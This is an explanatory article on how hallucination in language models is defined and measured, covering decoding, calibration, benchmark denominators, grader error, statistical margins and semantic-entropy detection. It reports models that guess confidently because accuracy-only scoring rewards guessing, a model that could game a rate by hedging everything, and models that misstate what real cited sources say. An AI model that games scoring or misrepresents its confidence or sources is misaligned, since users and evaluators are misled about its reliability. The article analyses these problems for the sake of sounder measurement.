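# Measuring hallucination in large language models, and what the measurements say about more capable systems

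## What counts as a hallucination, and what would it take to measure it?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as true without signalling doubt. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case or a date of birth in the same fluent tone it uses for correct facts. Researchers who work on text use the word for a fault, but *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it first had a favourable sense because users wanted software to add plausible detail to blurry images.

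A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by some stated total. People hope it will help them judge whether to rely on a given model, whether more capable models will be more truthful, and even whether people can reliably direct and stop such systems. But the rate depends on what the tester counts as a hallucination, and researchers agree on that less than their published percentages suggest.

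### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text the length of a word or less. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

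$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust them in post-training, often using human ratings. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

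Suppose someone asks in which year the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine. The answer is 2019. Suppose also that a model gives 2019 a probability of 0.5, 2021 a probability of 0.3 and 2018 a probability of 0.2 (and, for simplicity, that each year is one token). If the software draws at random in those proportions, half the answers are wrong. If it always takes the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding, the answer is right every time. A setting called temperature moves between the two: it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so that at $T = 0.5$ the year 2019 rises to 0.66 and only a third of the answers are wrong. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. One model, with one fixed set of probabilities, can therefore be wrong about the vaccine half the time, a third of the time or never. (Had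 2021 been its likeliest token, greedy decoding would have made it wrong always.)

Real models behave this way too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) varied a Llama model's temperature and top-p settings and found that its responses matched word for word only 34% of the time.

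The probabilities raise the hope that a model's own numbers might give its errors away. That depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

so that of all the answers it holds at 0.7, about 70% are right. This is a different property from knowing a lot. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori: a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little has to work out how far to trust it.

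An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The two models answered about the same share correctly, but o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. OpenAI blames this kind of guessing on scoring that counts only right answers. Under such scoring, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who tunes a model to these scores will end up with a model that guesses.

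### Wrong by what standard?

A tester has to compare a statement with something before calling it false or unsupported. Ji and colleagues compare it with a source text, because the older research concerned summaries and translations. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when an article dates the Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. They call it extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Their example is a summary that claims China had begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article did not mention. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true.

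People who ask a chatbot a question usually supply no source, and definitions of hallucination differ for this case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* distinguishes closed-domain hallucinations, where the model adds to a text it was told to stay within, from open-domain ones, where it confidently gives false information about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the word "extrinsic" but uses it for output that doesn't match the training data, and treats agreement with the world as a separate matter, called factuality.

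Bang and colleagues give examples of a false answer that is not a hallucination and a true answer that is. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, and names Tokyo as the host. They do not count this as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. In the second, a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, is asked where they took place according to the document, and answers "Paris". They count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

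This distinction makes sense because the two faults need different repairs: abstention prevents fabrication, but an out-of-date model needs new information. It is hard to apply, though, because hardly any outsider can search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and add questions about things that do not exist. A tester of factuality would grade most of those answers the same way. Kalai and colleagues note that in theory the two standards agree whenever the training data contain no errors, since the data would then not support any false statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes to treat all these cases as hallucination, defined as observable errors in a model's picture of the world. That may simplify the vocabulary, but testers still have to state whether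 they are checking answers against a document, the training data or the world.

Some errors can be detected without an outside reference, by checking the answer against the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3.

### One question, four responses

Even definitions that judge responses against facts about the world differ in how they treat uncertainty. For example, a model could respond to the earlier Ebola question with a correct answer, a wrong answer, a hedged answer or a refusal to answer.

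*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper behind SimpleQA, includes instructions for the model that grades responses. The grader must mark a wrong statement as incorrect even if the response hedges it with "I think" or "it is possible that". Kim and colleagues instead count only confident errors as hallucinations, and they treat a response as confident if it does not openly express uncertainty. They reason that a falsehood stated without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it.

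| Response | Grade under SimpleQA's instructions | Under the definition of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "2019." | Correct | Not a hallucination |
| "2021." | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 2021." | Incorrect | Expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination |

The third row affects how OpenAI's SimpleQA results should be read. OpenAI defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but in its SimpleQA table it equates the error rate with the hallucination rate. If the grading followed SimpleQA's published instructions, that error rate also includes wrong answers that the model hedged. The table doesn't show how many.

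Later benchmarks classify answers differently, and they don't agree with one another. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the same test, counts a response as not attempted if it offers several candidates without settling on one, but still counts a hedged response as incorrect if it commits to a wrong answer. So "2019 or 2021, I can't tell which" is not counted as an error, but "maybe 2021" is if the year is wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) calls the share of questions not attempted the "hedging rate", though most people would be more likely to call this declining to answer.

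The case for treating hedged answers as their own category seems strong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures that models cannot perfectly separate what they have right from what they have wrong. If so, a model that can only assert or withhold an answer must either withhold many correct answers or assert some false ones. An honest "maybe" gives it a third option. But if the definition of hallucination exempts hedged errors, a model could score a hallucination rate of zero by attaching "maybe" to everything. Such a definition therefore needs to be paired with a measure of calibration that checks whether the model hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

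The fourth response, abstaining, can still include a hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, includes a manual inspection of 64 responses in which models abstained. In 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64, or 17.2%, contained false or invented information. A grader that stops reading at "I'm not familiar with that" will miss these errors.

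### Five meanings of "measuring"

People who say they measure hallucination mathematically may be doing any of five things. A little notation keeps them apart. Let $h_i = 1$ if the response to question $i$ is a hallucination and 0 if it is not. The rate over $N$ questions is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask a model questions with known answers and count its wrong answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes one such test, AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One question is what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. Testers tell the model in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

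Flagging means giving each answer a score that should be higher when $h_i = 1$. The score might measure how much repeated samples disagree, as the three birthdays did. These scores rank answers by how suspect they are, but they don't give $r$, and a detector can rank answers well even if its scores can't be read as probabilities of hallucination.

Estimating $r$ without an answer key, from the probabilities the model assigns, is more ambitious. Because nobody observes any $h_i$, the estimate is only as good as the assumption that links those probabilities to the truth.

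Theorists try to prove a minimum, $r \geq L$, that holds for every model meeting certain conditions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Obtaining this figure doesn't require running a model, so it doesn't describe how any particular product behaves.

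Finally, an engineer may want to guarantee that $r \leq \alpha$ for a limit $\alpha$ chosen beforehand. The engineer usually grades a batch of examples, finds a confidence threshold that would have kept errors below the limit, and has the system abstain whenever its confidence is below that threshold. The guarantee applies to new questions that resemble the graded ones, but the system leaves some questions unanswered.

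These are easy to confuse, and some of the confusions are serious. A proof that $r$ is at least 20% for some class of facts does not mean that a chatbot "hallucinates 20% of the time", and a good detector is not evidence that errors are rare.

### What any measurement needs

A measurement of hallucination needs to define how to treat hedged answers, which sampling settings to use, and which total to use as the denominator. Rates with different denominators can both be valid, but they measure different things. In OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, which is 54% of the questions it attempted.

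Measuring hallucination also requires a defined set of questions, because the rate depends on both the model and the questions. A set designed to trip models up will give a higher rate than ordinary use. Published sets also become less reliable over time. Bang and colleagues warn that test questions leak into the web text that developers use to train the next generation of models, so they generate fresh questions for each evaluation.

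Measuring hallucination also requires a ground truth, which is the answer that testers accept as correct, or, if there isn't one, a substitute such as agreement among samples. The ground truth can be wrong. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions.

The last requirement is a known error, and published rates often come without one. Part of the error is chance. For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ independently drawn questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. A rate of 30% on 6,000 questions is good to about one percentage point either way, at the usual 95% level. The 17.2% in *PhantomBench* comes from 64 responses and, even if those were a random draw, could be off by nine points. The grader contributes the rest. If it misses a share $m$ of the hallucinations and wrongly fails a share $f$ of the acceptable responses,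 the rate it reports is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r(1-m) + (1-r)f$$

With $m = 0$ and $f = 3\%$, a true rate of 50% is measured as 51.5%, a negligible difference, but a true rate of 5% is measured as nearly 8%. As models hallucinate less, grader error may account for a larger share of their measured hallucination rate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* allows its grader, a Gemini model, to return "unknown" when it is unclear whether a response matches the reference answer, and reports that this made the grading more accurate.

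### GPT-4's factuality scores in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), on the company's leading model at the time, is a useful early case to check against these requirements. It reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model on nine internal factuality evaluations that the company designed to be adversarial. The score was accuracy, the share of answers that graders judged to agree with "human ideal responses". The system card repeats the 19-point figure as an improvement in avoiding open-domain hallucination and adds a 29-point improvement in avoiding closed-domain hallucination.

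OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement page describes the gain as "40% higher". If this is the same comparison in relative terms, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so about a third of GPT-4's answers still failed. Post-training greatly raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, but OpenAI found that it also made the model's calibration markedly worse on a sample of multiple-choice exam questions, on which the pretrained model had been well calibrated.

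For the open-domain test, OpenAI collected real-world data that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and wrote a factual version where it could. If the flagged text came from earlier models, as seems likely, the test overrepresented those models' mistakes, and a new model would look better on it than on questions in general. OpenAI had also used data from earlier models to train GPT-4 to hallucinate less, and readers could not tell whether that data resembled the test data. The graders for the closed-domain test included GPT-4 itself.

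In 2023, outsiders lacked most of what they needed to repeat the measurement. The questions and ideal responses were internal to OpenAI. The company also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not compare GPT-4's answers with what it had learned. The GPT-4 entry in a transparency index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, still lists the licence status of the training data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI also planned to update the model automatically and committed to supporting the fixed launch version only until 14 June, so later tests might have been run on a different model.

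## What does a published hallucination rate count?

Outsiders can check AA-Omniscience more closely than they could check OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test and ranks AI models by the results, has published its formulas, a sample of its questions and, for the first version, the full instructions to its grader. The company chooses questions with known answers, collects a model's responses, grades them, and divides the number of errors by a total. Every step affects the percentage, but for today's leading models the choice of total can matter most.

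### From a source text to a grade

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version of AA-Omniscience with GPT-5, which wrote questions from authoritative publications and then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too dependent on one document. For example, one question concerned remoteness of damage in contract law, which many cases have addressed, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They dropped a question about the exact date a programming language's documentation was last modified, because a person could know the language well without knowing that date.

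Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. This keeps the test useful for comparing strong models, but the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to questions of a different difficulty. They acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing might favour models from the same family, and that the questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources.

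The models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. A second model grades each response in one of four ways. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the accepted answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it can't be certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

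These grades are less distinct than the example suggests. If the accepted answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package, the grader is supposed to mark "1.5" as incorrect, even though the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the grader should mark the question as not attempted. Two of the examples also conflict: 100.2 million is correct when the accepted figure is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the accepted figure is 28. Such cases are probably rare, but they matter more once a model makes few real errors.

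For the first version, the team picked a Gemini model as grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, including GPT-5. The paper doesn't give the grader's own error rates. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company also cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions. Most models scored lower on the new version even though the models themselves had not changed.

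### What the errors are divided by

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, incorrectly and not at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$H = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

The divisor leaves out every question the model got right, so $H$ is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. The company also publishes accuracy, $c$, and a net score, $100(c - i)$, so a reader can find $i$, the share of all questions answered wrongly, by subtraction.

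Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, answered 58% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate is the share of the other 42% that it got wrong, so it was wrong on about 4.6% of all questions. Anyone who reads the 11% as a share of all questions overstates its errors more than twofold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) is 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or 69% of the 32% it didn't get right.

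Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to add two more models. One of them is Gemini 4 Argon, which is easy to confuse with Carbon. Argon's rate is 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly ($H$) | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
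| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

Several of these figures come from arithmetic on rounded numbers, so they could be off by a point or so. The last column counts only right and wrong answers as attempts. Including partly correct answers would lower its figures somewhat.

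All three measures rank the models in the same order here, but the gaps between the models differ. Fable 5.1's rate is about six times Carbon's under Artificial Analysis' formula and a little over three times Carbon's per question attempted. The last column is the one to use for estimating how many of a model's answers will be false.

$H$ is still useful because it separates a model's tendency to guess when it lacks the answer from how many questions it can answer correctly, which the other two measures mix together. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to the other ten. It is wrong on only 10% of all questions, which makes it look fairly careful, but its $H$ is 100% because it never abstains.

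$H$ still depends partly on how much a model knows, though. On 100 questions, a model that performs as Fable 5.1 did would have 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 declined or partly right. If it then learns the answers to five of those last ten and makes no new errors, its $H$ rises from 69% to 81%, because the same 22 errors are divided by 27 instead of 32. A model can therefore become more useful, and no less truthful, while its published hallucination rate gets worse. $H$ also covers a different set of questions for each model, and the ones that a knowledgeable model still misses are likely to be the hardest.

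### The small model with the lowest rate

In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the first version of the test, was 1%. It belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The most accurate model on the page, Fable 5.1, had a hallucination rate of about 73%.

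MiniCPM5-1B got its low rate by declining to answer the vast majority of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). A model that declines every question has $i = 0$ and $H = 0$, however many it could have answered correctly. MiniCPM5-1B's net score of −1 means that it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Together with the 1% rate, this implies that it was right on at most about 1% of the questions. Other models of its size guessed, and scored between −70 and −89. Declining was better than guessing, as the net scores show, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

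A user on the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked whether the result was a mistake, since the model appeared to beat the largest commercial systems. Someone, apparently one of the developers, replied that a small model can get a low rate by refusing often, and that people should read the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered. The developers had left the result out of their publicity for this reason.

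The choice of total can reverse a comparison between two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model in the same family, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, with a net score of −12. It was therefore wrong on 20% of all questions, against 24% for Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test. The small model's errors were 22% of the questions it did not answer correctly, against 73% for Fable 5.1, but 69% of the questions it attempted, against 26% for Fable 5.1. One could honestly report that the small model hallucinates about a third as often as Fable 5.1 or more than twice as often, depending on the total used.

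### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is uncertain. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and one in ten of B's guesses on the other 40 is right, B has the higher accuracy, with 64 right answers to A's 60. But B also gives 36 wrong answers, while A gives none.

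A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, then a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns on average

$$q - k(1 - q)$$

which is positive only if $q > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, every guess pays. With $k = 1$, which is the net score in AA-Omniscience, a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong, and Model B falls to 28 points while Model A stays at 60. With $k = 3$ a model should be at least 75% sure before it answers.

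The two small OpenAI models from the previous section fit this pattern, since o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With $k = 1$, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, and under Artificial Analysis' formula their hallucination rates would be 99% and 33%. This doesn't prove that accuracy scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in much more than how readily they abstain. An actual test would train the same model twice under different scoring rules. But the incentive to guess follows from how accuracy is calculated, and developers do compete on accuracy.

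OpenAI concludes that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of tests continue to reward guesses, and that the scoring of the main tests should change instead. The size of the penalty for wrong answers is harder to decide, because it depends on how much a false answer harms the person who receives it. Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, 46, but for every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses half a point, Fable 5.1 leads by 57 to 47. If each loses three points, Argon leads by 42 to 2. A person brainstorming questions for a pub quiz and a person checking a drug dose could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

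Penalties for wrong answers can also favor models that decline too often. In the first AA-Omniscience results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues note that no model did this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and they suggest a half-point penalty as a possible remedy. Models that guess fairly well would then score above zero, while the program that declines everything would still score zero.

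Artificial Analysis now includes the results in its overall ranking of models as two separate parts, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for $1 - H$. A program that declined every question would receive the full 5%. If a model with Fable 5.1's results learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy and lose about as much because $H$ would rise. The ranking does discourage bluffing, but such a model would gain almost nothing by learning answers it didn't know.

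### Long answers, citations and conversations

A page of text can mix true and false statements, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong like a short answer. In 2023 Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced *FActScore*, a widely copied method for scoring longer text. It splits a response into short claims that each state one fact, checks each claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. If a model's biography of a chemist contains 20 claims and the source supports 17, the response scores 85%.

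This makes the number of claims the divisor, and a rate per claim looks far smaller than a rate per response. If each claim has a probability $e$ of being false, independently of the others, then a response with $n$ claims contains at least one false claim with probability

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With $e = 5\%$ and $n = 20$ this is 64%. Errors in real text tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but the gap remains large. The score also does not measure what a response leaves out, so a model can do well on it by writing only a few safe sentences, much as MiniCPM5-1B kept its rate down by declining to answer.

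Claims that cite a source need a further check. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two institutes in Germany. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The researchers then check whether each cited source exists (reference grounding) and whether it supports the model's claim (content grounding). In one example, a model cited a real source for a claim about SimpleQA but made up part of what it said the source contained.

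The second check finds far more errors than the first. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a reference error rate of 38.6% and a content error rate of 83.9%. With web search, its rates fell to 7% and 29.5%, compared with 6.4% and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A tester who checked only whether the citations existed would have judged the two models about equally reliable with web search, and missed most of the errors of both.

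Using three turns also raises the measured rate. Later answers contained more hallucinations than earlier ones, which the researchers attribute to the model receiving the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Hallucinations did not increase in later programming answers, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower, moving from building something to repairing one function.

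The kind of question also affects the rate. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models usually declined to answer questions about things that didn't exist, but they hallucinated far more about obscure real things, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. A test that asked only about invented names would therefore have produced a lower hallucination rate than a test of obscure facts.

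The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated in "about 30 percent of cases" across all four subjects. The article doesn't specify whether a case is a claim, an answer or a conversation, so a reader can't tell how often a user would meet a false statement. The unit matters because an error rate of 5% per claim, at 20 claims per answer, would put at least one error in about 95% of three-turn conversations if the errors were independent.

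### How far chance can move a rate

Even with a clear divisor, a rate measured on a limited number of questions is an estimate. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 questions, a rate of 5%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 1000}$, or 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, from about 3.6% to 6.4%. If testers drew many such sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Another model with a measured rate of 6% could easily have a true rate no higher than the first model's.

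The formula should use the number of questions in the rate's divisor. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, but Carbon's 11% is a share of only the 1,260 or so that it failed to answer correctly, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points either way. Argon's 4% has a margin of about one point, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two. Rates for individual topics are much less precise. The test covers 42 topics, with an average of 71 questions each, and Carbon would fail to answer about 30 of those 71 correctly. If it gave wrong answers to three of those 30, its rate would be 10%, with an interval from roughly 2% to 27%.

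Running the test again with the same questions doesn't show how much the score would change with a different 6,000 questions, which is what the confidence interval describes. Jackson and colleagues gave some models the same questions ten times, found that their net scores barely changed, and concluded that one run was enough. Their result is reasonable evidence that random sampling of words has little effect on the total.

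The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. HalluHard's 950 conversations contain 2,850 answers, but an error in the first answer makes an error in the next more likely. If the correlation between answers in the same conversation were 0.5 (a figure invented for illustration), the 2,850 answers would carry as much information as 1,425 independent ones, and the interval would be about 40% wider. Claims within one answer are correlated too, so a tester who counts tens of thousands of claims may have much less evidence than the same number of independent claims would provide.

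When a model makes no errors at all, the usual formula fails, because it gives a standard error of zero. Testers can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result too surprising. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of no errors in $n$ independent questions is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

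If a model gives 300 answers without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true hallucination rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 answers without an error. That could still mean up to 1,000 hallucinations in every million answers, and a popular chatbot gives far more than a million.

### Correcting for a fallible grader

A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the grader's errors. Statisticians describe a grader with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If a tester knows both, the formula for the observed rate in the previous section can be turned around:

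$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reports a hallucination rate of 10%, the corrected rate is $(0.10 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.05/0.85$, or 5.9%. That is over 40% lower than the reported rate, even though most people would call this grader a good one.

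Suppose the same grader checks 1,000 responses from a better model, whose true rate is 1%. The grader catches nine of the ten hallucinations, but it also wrongly fails 5% of the 990 acceptable responses, or about 50. It reports a rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true one, and about 85% of the responses it flags are fine. If developers then halve the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to 5.4%. With 1,000 responses, a change that small could easily be due to chance, so the tester would probably not notice the improvement.

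The correction can recover the true rate only if the tester knows the grader's specificity accurately. If the 95% came from checking the grader on 400 acceptable responses, it has a margin of error of about two points either way. The corrected rate in the first example could then be anywhere from about 3.5% to 8%, before adding any uncertainty from the questions. Specificity may also vary with the model under test, since a grader that is accurate on one-word answers may do worse on long, qualified ones.

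Errors in the answer key have much the same effect as false alarms, because the grader then marks correct answers wrong. The Decoder gives an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, and reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1% on it. If the estimate is right, faults in the test may account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%.

When errors are rare, rechecking the flagged responses by hand is often more practical than correcting the total with a formula. Argon was marked wrong on only about 60 of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. If the answer key were wrong on 1% of the questions, and Argon answered half of those correctly, 15 of the 60 would be correct answers marked wrong. People could check all 60 in a few days, along with a random sample of the answers the grader passed, to estimate how many hallucinations it missed.

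## Can disagreement among a model's own answers reveal a hallucination?

Every rate in the previous section depends on an answer key. A doctor who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug has no key, and neither does a company whose customers ask thousands of new questions a day. But they can ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, a reader could tell without looking anything up that at least two were wrong.

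*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early detector, looks for disagreement among a model's own answers. It has the model write several more passages from the same prompt, then scores each sentence of the original passage by how far the new ones support it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the measures of support its developers tried, which range from overlap in wording to asking a language model whether the passages agree. Asking a language model worked best but took a lot of computing. The test material was a narrow set of 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

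Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced the disagreement to one precisely defined number, semantic entropy, which three of them had introduced a year earlier in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The 2024 paper uses it to detect what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right variant on one run and a different one on the next.

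### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If every distinct wording counts as a separate outcome, entropy can't distinguish a language model that gives the same answer each time from one that gives a different answer each time. Suppose ten answers to the Ebola question all give 2019, each in different words. Each wording has a share of one tenth, so the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the highest value ten answers can produce. Ten answers that name ten different years also score 2.30. Calculating entropy from the model's token probabilities instead of from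 counts also mixes differences in wording with differences in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues sort the answers by meaning first:

1. They draw ten answers at temperature 1. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and grade for correctness.
2. A second language model judges whether each answer entails another, that is, whether the other must be true if the first is. If the entailment runs in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. The judging model sees the question too, because "Paris" by itself entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.
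3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy of the result.

In symbols, the probability of a meaning $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum over all the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

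In practice they use each answer's average log-probability per token instead of the total, because long answers would otherwise look more uncertain just for being long. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification.

Some companies do not give users the token probabilities. For those models Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version, in which the probability of a meaning is simply the share of sampled answers that express it. It performed about as well as the full version. Say that six of ten answers to the Ebola question give 2019, three give 2021 and one gives 2018. Then

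$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The semantic entropy is 0 whether all ten give 2019 or all ten give 2021, because the formula doesn't take into account which year is correct.

The score measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, without judging any particular answer. In the 6/3/1 case, the model's best answer is probably 2019, which is correct, so a warning on it would be a false alarm. The samples can also miss an occasional error by chance. A model that gives a wrong year 5% of the time will still give the same year in all ten samples about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). More samples would help, but each one takes as much computation as a normal answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimator that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

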